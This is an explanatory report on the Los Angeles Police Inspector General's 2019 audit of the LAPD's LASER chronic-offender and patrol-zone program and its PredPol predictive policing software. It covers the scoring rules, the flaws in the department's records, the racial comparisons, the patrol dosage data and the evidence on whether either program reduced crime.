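# The Los Angeles Police Inspector General's 2019 audit of LASER and PredPol

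## The two programs and how the audit came to be ordered

In March 2019 Mark Smith, Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission, published the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, an audit of two programs through which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used data to decide where its officers should go and whom they should watch. LASER produced lists of people and maps of zones with a history of gun crime. PredPol was commercial software that forecast where vehicle crime would happen next. Smith found that police stations ran LASER in very different ways and that the department's records of officers' activity under both programs were unreliable. He could draw no firm conclusion about whether either program reduced crime. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that wants police surveillance abolished, had asked for the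 audit and also demanded that the city scrap both programs immediately.

### Who oversees the LAPD

At the time of the audit, the Police Commission, a board of five civilians, formally headed the LAPD. The mayor appoints the commissioners and the City Council confirms them. The commissioners set policy, and the chief carries it out and runs the department day to day. Commissioners are volunteers with other careers, though the Inspector General's office estimates their workload at 25 to 50 hours a week.

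The Inspector General works for the Los Angeles Police Commission, outside the chief's chain of command. Voters created the office in 1995 by amending the city charter. The charter gives the Inspector General the same access to police information as the commissioners have, and requires him to carry out any audit that a majority of them votes for. He can also start an audit on his own initiative unless a majority tells him to stop. The office can subpoena records, but it seldom needs to because it already has access. The commissioners can dismiss the Inspector General at will, and he cannot enforce the recommendations in his audits. His access is still useful, because anyone outside government who wants the same records has to file a request under state law and, if the department does not answer, go to court.

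### LASER

LASER stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. The program grew out of the Smart Policing Initiative, through which the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance funded ten police agencies to try evidence-based methods, each with a research partner. The LAPD chose the firm Justice & Security Strategies as its partner, and research began in 2009.

The LAPD divides the city into 21 geographic Areas, each with its own commanding officer, and LASER started in one of them, Newton, in September 2011. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, written by the program's designers, explains why they chose Newton. The Area had about 150,000 people in nine square miles and ranked third in the city for gun crime, and police counted 44 active gangs there. Its newly promoted captain was also open to using data. The designers compared their method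 to laser surgery on a tumor. Officers would "extract" violent repeat offenders from a neighborhood while doing as little harm as possible to the people around them.

LASER targeted people and places separately. To target people, analysts in each Area read through arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning someone, scored likely candidates on a points system, and put the top 12 on a list of Chronic Offenders. Officers then received a Chronic Offender Bulletin for each person, a sheet with their photograph, address, record and recent police contacts. To target places, analysts drew boxes called LASER Zones around clusters of gun crime. For at least nine months, patrol officers were to spend time in these zones between radio calls. Officers also picked out Anchor Points, specific places (usually businesses) that they linked to the crime in a zone.

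Newton remained the only Area with LASER until 2015, when the LAPD extended it to 77th Street, Southwest and Southeast Areas after a year of high violent crime there. Four more Areas joined in each of the next three years, bringing the total to 16 of 21 by 2018, with the last five due in 2019. Other details in the Inspector General's review show that this count is imprecise. Central and West Los Angeles Areas, both among the 16, still had no zones in the tracking system in December 2018, and the five Areas that had supposedly not started already had people in the Chronic Offender database.

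Federal grants of $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014 paid for most of LASER. Of the roughly $900,000 the LAPD spent, $413,000 went to Justice & Security Strategies, which had helped design LASER and also produced the studies reporting its success in Newton. The total leaves out indirect costs, such as the applications the department used to track the zones. These cost about $1.8 million a year, although LASER accounted for only part of their use.

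### PredPol and Palantir

PredPol, short for "predictive policing", was software from a private company. Courthouse News reported that Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of PredPol's creators. The LAPD first used the software in Foothill Area in 2011, the same year that LASER began, and later made it available in every Area. The software used ten years of crime reports to mark small boxes on a map where crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers who were not answering calls were to go to these boxes and be seen there. The LAPD used PredPol for vehicle theft and for burglary or theft from vehicles. By the time of the audit, the company was providing it for free.

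PredPol used no information about named individuals, so it could not put anyone on a list. Of the two programs, only PredPol used an algorithm to make its selections. In LASER, analysts added up the points and drew the zones, and an Area's commanding officer approved the results.

Both programs used Palantir, a data platform that searches many police databases at once. LASER analysts used it to check candidates' histories and generate bulletins. According to the designers, this cut the work on each bulletin from about an hour to between three and five minutes. Palantir's dashboards also showed crime figures for LASER Zones and PredPol locations alongside the time police vehicles had spent there, which the LAPD called "dosage."

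Some press accounts overstated the platform's role. *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods*, in Courthouse News, described Palantir as identifying the hotspots and creating the list of people, but LAPD analysts drew the zones with separate mapping software. Palantir spokesperson Lisa Gordon told The Appeal, for *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*, that choosing and vetting people for the bulletins was "a human-driven process". Smith's account of the procedure supports this. Most of what he went on to criticize in LASER was therefore the work of police staff who followed loose rules and used software to work faster.

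### The coalition's campaign

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* that it was founded in 2011 and is based in Skid Row, in downtown Los Angeles. It wants to abolish what it calls the police state. On May 10, 2017, it asked the LAPD for records on LASER, including the grant applications, the criteria for listing people and every bulletin the department had made.

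California's Public Records Act gives an agency ten days to respond to a request. The LAPD took almost four weeks, then asked for 14 more days, and in July promised to deliver the records by the 29th. Emails attached to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*, the lawsuit it drew up in February 2018, support this timeline. According to the suit, the LAPD never provided any records.

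The coalition obtained some records by going to court. By May 2018 it had LASER documents from October 2017, including the checklist analysts used to score people and an instruction that each Area keep at least a dozen bulletins active. It was still waiting for others, including records on LASER's funding and data sources. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported in April 2019, after Smith had finished his audit, that a trial over further records was set for that August.

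On May 8, 2018 the coalition published a report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which argued that predictive policing worked as a "racist feedback loop." In this account, officers stop Black and Latino people more often, police use records of those stops to put people on lists and neighborhoods on maps, and the lists and maps lead officers to make more stops. As evidence the coalition cited 484,000 pedestrian stops between July 2012 and June 2014, of which 33 percent were of Black people, 46 percent of Latinos and 17 percent of white people. These figures describe the kind of police records that were later used in LASER, but they cannot show what the program did, because they cover the whole city in years when it ran only in Newton. A survey of 300 residents adds little, because only six of them (2 percent) said that officers stopped them at least 11 times a week.

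Deputy Chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept (2018) that people dropped off the Chronic Offender list if officers stopped having contact with them. But the purpose of the list was to draw officers' attention to those people, and nobody told them when they came off it. "I don't think it's an ideal system," Kato said.

The coalition's report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), did not seek more "transparency" or "oversight" because it regarded policing as violent and flawed by design, according to the summary on the report's Community Resource Hub page. Yet the coalition's MoveOn petition, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, demanded both an immediate end to the programs and a thorough audit of them by Smith "to expose the human rights violations of our communities". So the coalition wanted the audit to provide evidence for ending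 the programs, not advice on running them better.

### The hearing, the motion and the suspension

The Police Commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing at City Hall on July 24, 2018. The LAPD's notice (2018) lists four presenters: the Inspector General's office, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, the coalition and the LAPD. The discussion covered license plate readers and video systems as well as LASER and PredPol. Coalition members argued that parole status and gang membership could stand in for race even if the LAPD kept race out of its data, MyNewsLA later reported.

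Three weeks later, on August 14, the commissioners voted unanimously for an audit. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith, who introduced the motion, said the audit would examine how effective the programs were and how they had affected communities of color in particular. Cynthia McClain-Hill, who was about to leave the board, supported Goldsmith. The commissioners also passed McClain-Hill's separate motion to review and modify the bulletins, though she thought "they should be discontinued".

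Hamid Khan of the coalition told the same meeting that the programs gave police a "license" to profile by race, and that anything short of dismantling them would be "smoke and mirrors". In the meantime, the coalition wanted the LAPD to disclose where the hotspots were, how many police shootings had happened in them, who was on the list, and how people could contest being listed.

After the July hearing, the LAPD told Areas to stop entering data on Chronic Offenders, and in August it suspended that part of LASER while it worked on a revised version. Chief Michel Moore later told the commissioners that he had acted because of public criticism, and that to let the program continue "was counter to public trust". The department did not tell the public about the suspension. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports that Jamie Garcia, a coalition organizer,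 learned of it only from Smith's report, seven months later.

Smith was examining a list of people, which the LAPD had frozen, and a set of patrol zones, which it was still using. The department went on tracking patrols in these LASER Zones, of which there were 40 in December 2018. MuckRock therefore went too far when it described the freeze as a suspension of LASER as a whole.

### What the audit covered

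Besides LASER and PredPol, the audit briefly covered ELUCD, a company that surveys public opinion of the police through advertisements on phones and computers. The LAPD had no contract with ELUCD. Courthouse News reported that the August vote also covered Suspicious Activity Reporting, a program for logging behavior that might indicate terrorism. Smith left that program out of the audit and reviewed it separately, in a report that the Inspector General's *Audit Reports* page dates to June 7, 2019. His office was responsible for reviewing the program every year, as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2021) noted in a letter to him complaining that he had fallen behind.

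Smith began by asking the LAPD for all its documents on the programs. LASER was then in its eighth year, but its written rules were thin. The department sent him a basic protocol for choosing Chronic Offenders, a document suggesting how to follow up on them, and some slide presentations. His staff met the department's commanders and then visited eight Areas, two in each of the city's four police bureaus, to ask the people running LASER what they did in practice. The Office of the Inspector General describes all eight as having used LASER for more than two years, but its own chronology shows that Foothill, Hollywood, Mission and Olympic Areas joined only in 2017, so those four had passed two years barely, if at all.

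Most of the evidence came from records. The auditors analyzed the Chronic Offender database, which held 637 people when the LAPD froze it, and sorted its 2,250 updates by the kind of police activity they described. They requested every bulletin made since LASER began and checked the files of 101 listed people in detail. They also searched for misconduct complaints and uses of force connected with the list. For the location-based programs, they relied mainly on position data from devices in patrol cars. They used this data to compare time spent in LASER Zones in 2017 and 2018 with violent crime there, and to count visits to PredPol boxes during January 2019.

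The audit's list of methods includes no interviews with people on the Chronic Offender list or with residents of the zones. For outside views, the auditors reviewed feedback the public had already given the Commission. To learn about the effect on any listed person, they depended largely on what officers had chosen to write down.

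## The list of "chronic offenders": how people were chosen and what the audit found

### From arrest report to bulletin

Each Area had a Crime Intelligence Detail, a small team of officers and civilian analysts. Every day they went through arrest reports, investigative reports and officers' field interview cards, looking for violence or guns. When a name stood out, an analyst did a "work-up", checking the person's history in Palantir and other police systems and adding up points to rank them against others already picked out. The Intercept described the first stage, before any points were added up, as subjective because the analyst decided whose records were relevant enough to pursue.

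From 2017, each Area had to name five to ten "back-ups" in addition to its top 12, who would move up when someone on the list went into custody. Every Area had to name 12 people, however little gun crime it had, so being a Chronic Offender meant only that a person outscored the other candidates in the same Area.

The Area's commanding officer assigned each person on the list to a unit, such as patrol, gang or parole officers, which was to report back every two weeks. The LAPD suggested four kinds of follow-up: sending the person a letter, checking for outstanding warrants, checking that the person was complying with parole or probation, and visiting the person at home to offer help from social services. Other officers saw the bulletin at roll call and could open it on the computers in their cars.

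A Chronic Offender bulletin gave officers no legal ground to stop anyone. Its standard wording, which the City Attorney's office approved in 2011, stated that the person was not wanted and that officers needed additional specific facts before detaining or arresting him. Deputy Chief Dennis Kato likewise told the public broadcaster WOSU (2018) that officers who saw a Chronic Offender should "pay attention to his activity" and stop him if they had a lawful reason. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork with the LAPD in 2015, told The Appeal that officers knew the bulletins did not give them probable cause. They still talked about approaching people because "you might catch them doing something".

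The department's written instructions were less clear than the bulletin. They told officers they "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go", and that stops should be legal "in many situations". The Office of the Inspector General wanted "many" changed to "all". One Area's bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

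### The points

The LAPD and its research partner wrote the original scoring rule for the Newton pilot, and the department changed two of the rule's five parts in 2017. The table applies both versions to a hypothetical man. He is on probation, and police records list him as a gang member. In the past two years, officers have arrested him for two robberies, one involving a handgun, and have recorded four "quality police contacts" with him.

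| Criterion | Original rule | His points | 2017 rule | His points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years | 5 |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on his record | 5 | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years | 10 |
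| "Quality police contacts" in the last two years | 1 each | 4 | 1 each | 4 |
| Total | | 24 | | 29 |

The 2017 formula was more expansive, as The Appeal described it, for someone with several recent arrests, but it ignored older arrests. If this man had no further dealings with the police for two years and was still on probation, he would keep 20 points under the original rule but only 10 under the new one.

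Under the original rule, a person could get at most 20 points from everything except police contacts. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance report on the Newton pilot, the top scorer there had 31 points and each of the top ten had more than 25, so the top scorer must have had at least 11 contacts and the others at least six each. Many people with serious records could reach 20 points, and above that only police contacts determined who ranked higher.

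The definition of a "quality" contact therefore mattered a great deal, but the LAPD never put one in writing. Staff told the auditors that it meant a field interview card describing an incident that involved a gun. In CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*, Jamie Garcia of the coalition said that every card earned a point. The auditors' figures make it hard to believe that the staff's definition was always followed. Several people had between 20 and 45 contact points, which under that definition would mean a gun-related encounter with police at least every five weeks or so for two years. Some analysts were probably counting ordinary stops. The Appeal found an early work-up of a man whom officers had stopped twice in a day on four occasions within six weeks. If every stop counted, those eight stops would have earned him more points than a violent crime.

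The LAPD also gave analysts no written guidance on which offenses counted as "violent crime", whether carrying a gun was the same as having "used a gun", or how to establish that someone belonged to a gang. It did not tell them how to treat an arrest that prosecutors rejected or that ended without a conviction, so the man in the invented example might keep his ten points for robbery even if prosecutors dropped both cases.

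Going into custody was the only way off the list that the instructions described. Brayne told The Appeal that two years without police contact could be enough to come off it.

### What the Areas did

When the auditors visited eight Areas, they found that several had stopped following even these loose rules. Five took names from patrol officers or detectives by word of mouth. Three said they calculated points for the people referred to them, but only for the database entry, so a recorded score doesn't prove that anyone used it to choose the person. Two Areas ignored the points. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime, although LASER targeted gun and gang violence.

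How police treated people on the list also depended on where those people lived. Four Areas sent letters telling people that the LAPD had identified them as having repeated arrests. The letters urged them to avoid further crime and gave contacts for organizations that could help. The other four Areas sent no letters. Two Areas did no follow-up, while another told patrol officers to try to contact people every day.

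Three of the eight put all their Chronic Offenders on a single sheet, and two made no bulletins. The combined sheets left out details such as the kinds of arrest that had put someone on the list. Newton produced 124 bulletins between July 2011 and June 2012, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance. Newton gave the auditors four bulletins and reported that none had gone out to officers.

Smith wrote that staff often had "compelling reasons" for departing from the rules, and that some had stopped handing out bulletins because residents objected to them. These departures may well have spared people some unwanted attention, but they also meant that "Chronic Offender" had no consistent meaning across the city, so the citywide figures combine several different programs.

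### The database

Areas had marked 234 of the 637 people in the database as active and the other 403 as inactive, using a checkbox they could tick or untick. They recorded no dates for either status, so the auditors could not tell how long anyone had been on the list. The 637 do not include everyone ever listed under LASER, because the LAPD created the database in 2017 and did not transfer all of the Areas' earlier records. Courthouse News reported in August 2018 that the department had produced more than 800 bulletins.

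Of the 637 people, 112 had zero points, including 37 of those marked active. Smith said that some Areas chose people on referral and never scored them, so a zero probably means that nobody calculated the person's score. Critics have interpreted the zeros in ways the audit does not support. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council cites the audit for the claim that a fifth of the people targeted had no past arrests, and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition later wrote that a fifth had "zero prior arrests or police contact".

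Smith also writes that about 59 percent of people in the database had 25 points or fewer. The chart in his appendix shows 370 such people, or 58 percent. If people with zero points are excluded, the share falls to 49 percent.

The audit's best-known figure is that 44 percent of Chronic Offenders had at most one arrest for violent crime, which CBS News reported as "almost half." The figure covers only the 255 people whose points the database broke down by category. Of these, 34 had no violent-crime arrests and 78 had one. The auditors could not calculate the figure for the other 382 people because the database lacked this breakdown for them.

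The 44 percent figure is uncertain even for the 255, because the auditors divided each person's points for violence by five instead of counting arrests. Under the original rule, someone with ten violent crimes on his record got the same five points as someone with one, and under the 2017 rule, arrests more than two years old earned no points. Smith did not say which rule each score followed. The figure shows that many people got onto the list with few points for violence, which is a fair criticism of a program meant for the most violent offenders, but it does not show that they had little violence in their past.

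To check the scores, the auditors examined the files of 101 people listed as active, taking the two highest scorers and the three lowest in each Area where there were enough. They found people who were already in custody, people arrested only for non-violent crimes, and scores that were missing, too high or too low. They received no bulletin for 42 of the 101, though some of the missing bulletins may have existed, because the LAPD had no policy on keeping them. Because the auditors picked extreme scores, the results show what kinds of error occurred but cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the whole list.

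### What happened to the people listed

The auditors sorted the database's 2,250 updates as follows:

| Type of entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Arrest | 34% |
| Parole or probation check, or other attempt to make contact | 20% |
| Traffic or pedestrian stop | 14% |
| Information, such as a release from custody or a death | 10% |
| Attempt to watch the person | 9% |
| Letter | 7% |

In about 70 percent of attempts to contact or watch someone, officers reported that they could not find the person. These failed searches made up about a fifth of all entries. The auditors found 79 entries that used stock phrases to report a failed search, which leaves some doubt about how hard officers had looked.

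Almost 30 percent of the people had no updates, and another 18 percent had only one. Fourteen people had between 20 and 34 updates each. Even for this group, the auditors could attribute only 12 face-to-face contacts to LASER. They concluded that the program's direct impact on most of the people it selected appeared "somewhat limited in scope".

The records do not fully support that conclusion. Smith acknowledged that his staff could not tell whether about half of the entries were related to LASER. Most of the uncertain ones were arrests and stops, which together made up 48 percent of the total, or nearly 1,100 entries. An officer might have arrested someone because of a bulletin, or an analyst might have come across an unrelated arrest and copied it into the database. Even if only a quarter of those arrests and stops resulted from LASER, that would be about 270.

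Missing entries are also weak evidence that nothing happened, because an Area that kept poor records would look the same as one that left people alone. And an update could not show whether an officer who recognized someone from a bulletin treated him differently during a routine traffic stop.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance reported that by August 2012 police had arrested 87 of the Newton pilot's 124 Chronic Offenders at least once. Analysts had chosen these people partly for their arrest records, so many of them might have been arrested again without LASER. Neither the pilot's designers nor Smith compared them with similar people who were not on any Area's list.

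Smith also searched for complaints and uses of force involving the 637 people. One misconduct complaint appeared to result from a person being on the list. One use of force appeared to result from LASER activity, but it was not in the department's most serious category, which includes shootings. The auditors could not tell whether LASER was a factor in seven more complaints, which involved four people.

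There was only one complaint, but this is not very reassuring, since people could hardly complain about a list they did not know they were on. Letters accounted for about 160 updates, enough to reach at most a quarter of the people in the database. Kato told WOSU that he would tell anyone who asked at a station whether they were on the list, but few people would have had reason to ask. Garcia told MuckRock that the audit had ignored the program's effect on human and civil rights. Smith had looked for such effects, but almost entirely in records the police had made.

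### Race

The database had no field for race, so the auditors looked up the race of each active person and compared the results with LAPD arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

| | Active Chronic Offenders (233 people) | Violent-crime arrests, 2012–2018 (82,808 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |

The first column has 233 people because one of the 234 active entries was a duplicate. Smith wrote that the list's racial makeup roughly matched that of people arrested, and he raised no concern about it. He did point out that men were over-represented, making up 93 percent of the list but 79 percent of arrests. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has since claimed that nearly half the people targeted were Black, compared with 31 percent in the audit. The audit's figure is still more than three times the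 Black share of the city's population, which the coalition puts at less than a tenth.

There is a good case for comparing the list with arrests. LASER was supposed to find people involved in violent crime, and analysts looked for them in police reports, not in the whole population. A comparison with the city's residents would combine any bias in how analysts chose people with every earlier cause of unequal arrest rates, including real differences in who commits violence. Arrests for robbery or assault also usually begin with a victim's report, so they depend less than drug arrests on where officers patrol. In the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the LAPD's defenders made the related argument that much violent crime happens in poor communities of color. Chief Michel Moore stressed that the algorithms did not use race.

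The comparison can show whether LASER made the racial disparity in arrests worse, but not whether the arrests were fair to begin with. If officers arrested Black and Latino people too readily, a list built from those arrests would repeat the pattern and still match the baseline almost perfectly.

The match is also rougher than it looks from the percentages. Some Areas listed people for property crime, so violent-crime arrests were not always the right comparison. The baseline counts arrests, so someone arrested three times is counted three times. It also covers the whole city, although each Area drew up its own list of about a dozen people regardless of how much violence it had. One Area could have listed far more Black people than its arrests would predict, and another far fewer, and the citywide total would not show it. Comparing Area by Area would avoid this, but with about 11 active people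 in each, the results would mean little.

When Smith presented the audit in March 2019, the coalition repeated its objection that gang and parole records stand in for race. It argued that Black and Latino people make up a large share of both groups, MyNewsLA reported. Gang membership and probation gave the invented man ten of his points, regardless of what he had done in the past two years. The LAPD had not told analysts how to decide who was a gang member. One officer told Brayne that the department used points because it did not want to "make it look like we're creating a gang depository", according to The Appeal. Smith could have tested the objection by removing the gang and parole points from the detailed scores and seeing who dropped down the rankings, but his review includes no such test.

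The coalition's feedback argument also applied to the points, since each stop could add one and help keep a person on the list. "How are you ever going to get off the list?" Garcia asked CBS News. Six more police contacts would add six points to the hypothetical man's score, more than another robbery arrest would, even if he committed no crime.

The rule made this feedback possible, but it is unclear how often it happened. If analysts counted only incidents involving guns, most stops would have added no points. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five contact points, and officers often failed to find the people they were looking for. The feedback is most plausible for the few people who had 20 or more points from contacts. By the time Smith published his review, the LAPD had proposed removing gang membership and police contacts from any future scoring.

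## Patrol zones, PredPol and the effect on crime

### Drawing the zones

To draw a LASER Zone, an analyst loaded an Area's violent and gun-related crimes into mapping software, which colored the map by how closely the incidents clustered, from white for an isolated incident through yellow, orange and red to scarlet for the densest clusters. The analyst drew a box around the densest part, favoring busy commercial streets. The Area's commanding officer could accept the box, resize it or reject it. After nine to 12 months, the Area could keep the zone if crime there was still high, or replace it with a new zone elsewhere if crime had dropped.

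Choosing zones this way makes their results hard to interpret. Crime in any small area rises and falls from year to year, and an analyst looking for the worst places will pick some that are having an unusually bad year. Many of those would improve the next year even without extra patrols, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Officers and detectives who knew a zone then named its Anchor Points. The LAPD's materials suggested drastic measures for these places, including evictions and action over business permits. The Office of the Inspector General found little sign of either in the 766 activities officers had logged. Directed patrols appeared in 39 percent of entries and foot patrols in 35 percent. Officers contacted an owner or manager in 14 percent, mostly to give advice or ask for information. They recorded arrests in 82 entries, or 11 percent, although Smith's text gives about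 14 percent.

Smith wrote that the "vast majority" of Anchor Points were businesses or shopping areas. His appendix lists 77 Anchor Points, 47 of which fit that description. The others include 12 parks, three shelters, two homeless encampments, a school and an apartment. He also wrote that the data raised no concern about police targeting residences. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of the apartment, and of the shelters and encampments if those count as homes.

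### Time spent in the zones

Most patrol cars carried a GPS device that automatically logged their time inside a zone. Officers in other cars entered it by hand. For 2018 the system recorded 138,498 hours of dosage, but 70,975 of those hours, or 51 percent, came from vehicles marked "not in service". The LAPD said these were empty parked cars and argued that even an empty police car deters crime.

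Many of the cars recorded in the zones were probably parked at police facilities. Hollenbeck, Southwest and Hollywood Areas each had a zone that included one, so cars parked there added to the zone's dosage around the clock. Smith estimated that these cars contributed up to a third of the citywide dosage, the total time police were recorded as spending in the zones.

Excluding the not-in-service time leaves 67,529 hours over 365 days, or 185 hours a day. Across 40 zones, that averages 4.6 hours per zone per day. Hollenbeck's three zones raised this average because they got about 20 hours a day each, while the other 37 averaged 3.4.

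Officers coded the remaining time as follows:

| Vehicle status | Hours in 2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At the scene, usually of a radio call | 26,540 | 39% |
| No status entered | 11,688 | 17% |
| "Code Six", mainly officer-initiated activity | 9,365 | 14% |
| Follow-up at a scene | 6,521 | 10% |
| En route | 3,741 | 6% |
| At a station | 3,312 | 5% |
| Everything else | 6,362 | 9% |

Code Six covers pedestrian stops, vehicle stops and extra patrol, so it is the closest category to what officers were supposed to do with their free time under LASER. Code Six time works out to about 38 minutes per zone per day, though the figure in Smith's text is 30. About 42 percent of Code Six events lasted six minutes, the shortest time the system could record.

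Radio calls, the largest category, make it hard to judge LASER by dosage. Officers answering a call would have gone to that address whether or not it was in a zone. More crime also leads to more calls, which increase dosage, so the figure partly measures the crime that patrols were supposed to reduce.

### Crime inside and outside the zones

Between 2017 and 2018, dosage rose 5 percent and violent crime inside the zones fell 5 percent. In the rest of the same Areas, violent crime fell 4 percent. The quarterly figures, each compared with the same quarter a year earlier, show no sign that more dosage went with less crime:

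| Quarter of 2018 | Change in dosage | Change in violent crime in zones |
|---|---|---|
| First | +23% | −2% |
| Second | +17% | 0% |
| Third | 0% | −10% |
| Fourth | −17% | −9% |

The results by Area are slightly more favorable to LASER. In Newton, dosage rose 30 percent and violent crime in the zones fell 23 percent. Violent crime fell by at least 3 percent in all but one of the Areas that increased dosage by more than 10 percent. But in Olympic, dosage and violent crime both rose 5 percent, and in three Areas crime rose in the zones while it fell around them.

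The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 Areas, and the same or worse in six. If the zones had no effect and each Area's result were a coin toss, they would do better in at least seven Areas half the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if they did better in at least ten, which would happen about 5 percent of the time.

None of this shows that the zones failed. Eight of the 13 Areas had joined LASER before 2017 and four more joined that year, so Smith was mostly comparing one year of LASER with another. A benefit that began earlier could have been present in both years. He also had no control group, since analysts had picked the zones because they were worse than the streets nearby. The comparison would overstate the zones' benefit if patrols pushed crime onto nearby streets, and understate it if they deterred crime there too.

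Other police work was changing at the same time. Four Areas in and around South Los Angeles had Community Safety Operations Centers, which combined LASER with several other strategies, and the LAPD suspended the Chronic Offender part of LASER in August 2018. Because of these changes and the unreliable dosage figures, Smith could not separate the effect of the zones from everything else.

### The earlier success in Newton

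The LAPD's best evidence for LASER came from the pilot. Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that had helped design the program, reported in a 2018 summary that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That is a bigger drop than chance alone usually produces in numbers this small. But the LAPD had chosen Newton partly for its high level of gun crime, so some improvement was likely even without LASER. The 2011 count also includes four months when LASER was running.

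The Smart Policing Initiative's *Reducing Gun-Related Violence through Operation LASER* (2012) contains a more careful analysis. The evaluators took monthly crime figures from January 2006 to June 2012, estimated the existing trend, and tested whether crime fell faster once LASER began. Violent crime in Newton dropped by a further 5.4 crimes a month, and homicide and robbery also fell significantly. Gun crime, the program's main target, did not fall significantly, and the evaluators suggested that ten months of data might be too few to detect a change.

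The evaluators ran similar models for 18 other Areas and wrote that the Newton results did not appear there, which they called strong evidence that LASER had caused the decline. But they reported in a footnote that the models had found four declines elsewhere that matched Newton's, all of which they dismissed as statistical artifacts. They may have been right, but they had an interest in the answer, since two of the ten authors worked for Justice & Security Strategies and seven for the LAPD.

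The firm's researchers published a second study in 2013, which used smaller police districts. The *Individuals* part of the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a database that rates policing research, classes the study as moderately rigorous and lists "no evidence of effect" for the Chronic Offender component. Smith knew of no evaluation of LASER in any Area after the pilot.

### How PredPol chose its boxes

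PredPol worked from the type, place, date and time of past crimes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the algorithm they tested with the LAPD. It borrows from earthquake research, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely for a while. The algorithm divides an Area into square boxes and estimates the current rate of crime in each:

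rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω·e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate and t is the time since each past crime. The second part adds a temporary "aftershock" for every crime, where θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off and ω controls how quickly the added risk fades.

With invented values of 0.01 crimes a day for μ, 0.1 for θ and 0.1 per day for ω, a car theft yesterday would add about 0.009 to the rate, nearly doubling it. After 30 days the same theft would add only 0.0005. The software estimated the real values from past crimes, ranked the boxes and showed officers the top 20 on a map.

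In the trial the algorithm used the previous 365 days of crime reports. Smith wrote that the version he reviewed used ten years.

He also described each box as "a 500 square foot area", which would be about 22 feet on a side. The boxes in the trial measured 150 by 150 meters, or about 500 by 500 feet. That is about 250,000 square feet, 500 times as large. Mohler and colleagues chose that size to match a city block in Foothill Area.

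### Visits to the boxes

The LAPD had two main systems for measuring PredPol dosage. Palantir relied on officers to enter a code when they reached a box and close it when they left, while PredPol's own system used GPS. According to Palantir's data, dosage rose 41 percent between 2017 and 2018, to 28,264 hours, and vehicle crime fell 3 percent.

The auditors then compared the two systems. For Devonshire Area, Palantir showed 3,877 hours in the year and PredPol showed 901. For Harbor, Palantir showed nine hours and PredPol showed 373. Officers forgetting to log in or out could explain errors in both directions. Because of the mismatch, the auditors did not continue the comparison between dosage and crime.

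The Inspector General's office used PredPol's GPS data to see how often police visited the boxes in January 2019 and how long they stayed. Patrol cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes and spent about 1,293 hours there. About 74 percent of visits lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably driving through or past. Two-thirds of the boxes had ten visits or fewer. Inspector General Smith concluded that PredPol's impact on the community seemed limited.

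That is reasonable for a typical visit, but the visits under a minute made up at most 184 of the 1,293 hours. The other quarter of visits, about 200 a day across the city, accounted for at least 86 percent of the time. Visits were also concentrated, with at least 40 percent going to 14 percent of the boxes. Smith's data could not show what officers did on the longer visits, or whether officers made them because of PredPol.

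Officers were not patrolling for some of that time. The two boxes with the most hours had 458 and 189 visits and accounted for 30 percent of all visits longer than an hour. Both contained police facilities. The auditors checked the logs for five visits of more than ten hours and found that the officers had apparently been working elsewhere.

Smith reported that the boxes PredPol picked were spread across all 21 Areas and that the busiest were in commercial districts or at police facilities. But the counts covered only boxes that police had visited, and a box on a shopping street can still be in a mostly Black or Latino neighborhood. Smith did not compare the racial makeup of the chosen places with the rest of the city, test whether crimes happened in the boxes, or examine the software.

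Hamid Khan of the coalition later referred to the Inspector General's "inability to audit Predpol" (Khan, 2020, *Letter to LA Police Commission Re Predpol*). Smith did audit the patrol records, but found them too unreliable to show whether the program worked.

### Did PredPol predict and prevent crime?

The trial published in 2015 did test the predictions. Each day in Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest Areas, the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose boxes, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked the same, so officers did not know which they had. The trial covered 510 days across the three Areas between November 2011 and January 2013.

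To keep patrols from affecting the results, Mohler and colleagues measured each method's accuracy in Southwest on days when officers had the other method's map. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, compared with 2.1 percent for the analyst's boxes and 1.0 percent for randomly placed boxes. The algorithm did clearly better than the analyst, but more than 95 percent of these crimes happened outside its boxes. Over about 4,680 box-shifts (20 boxes, twice a day, for 117 days), 46 of the crimes happened inside them, so an officer who spent a whole 12-hour shift in one box would have had about a 1 percent chance of a target crime happening there.

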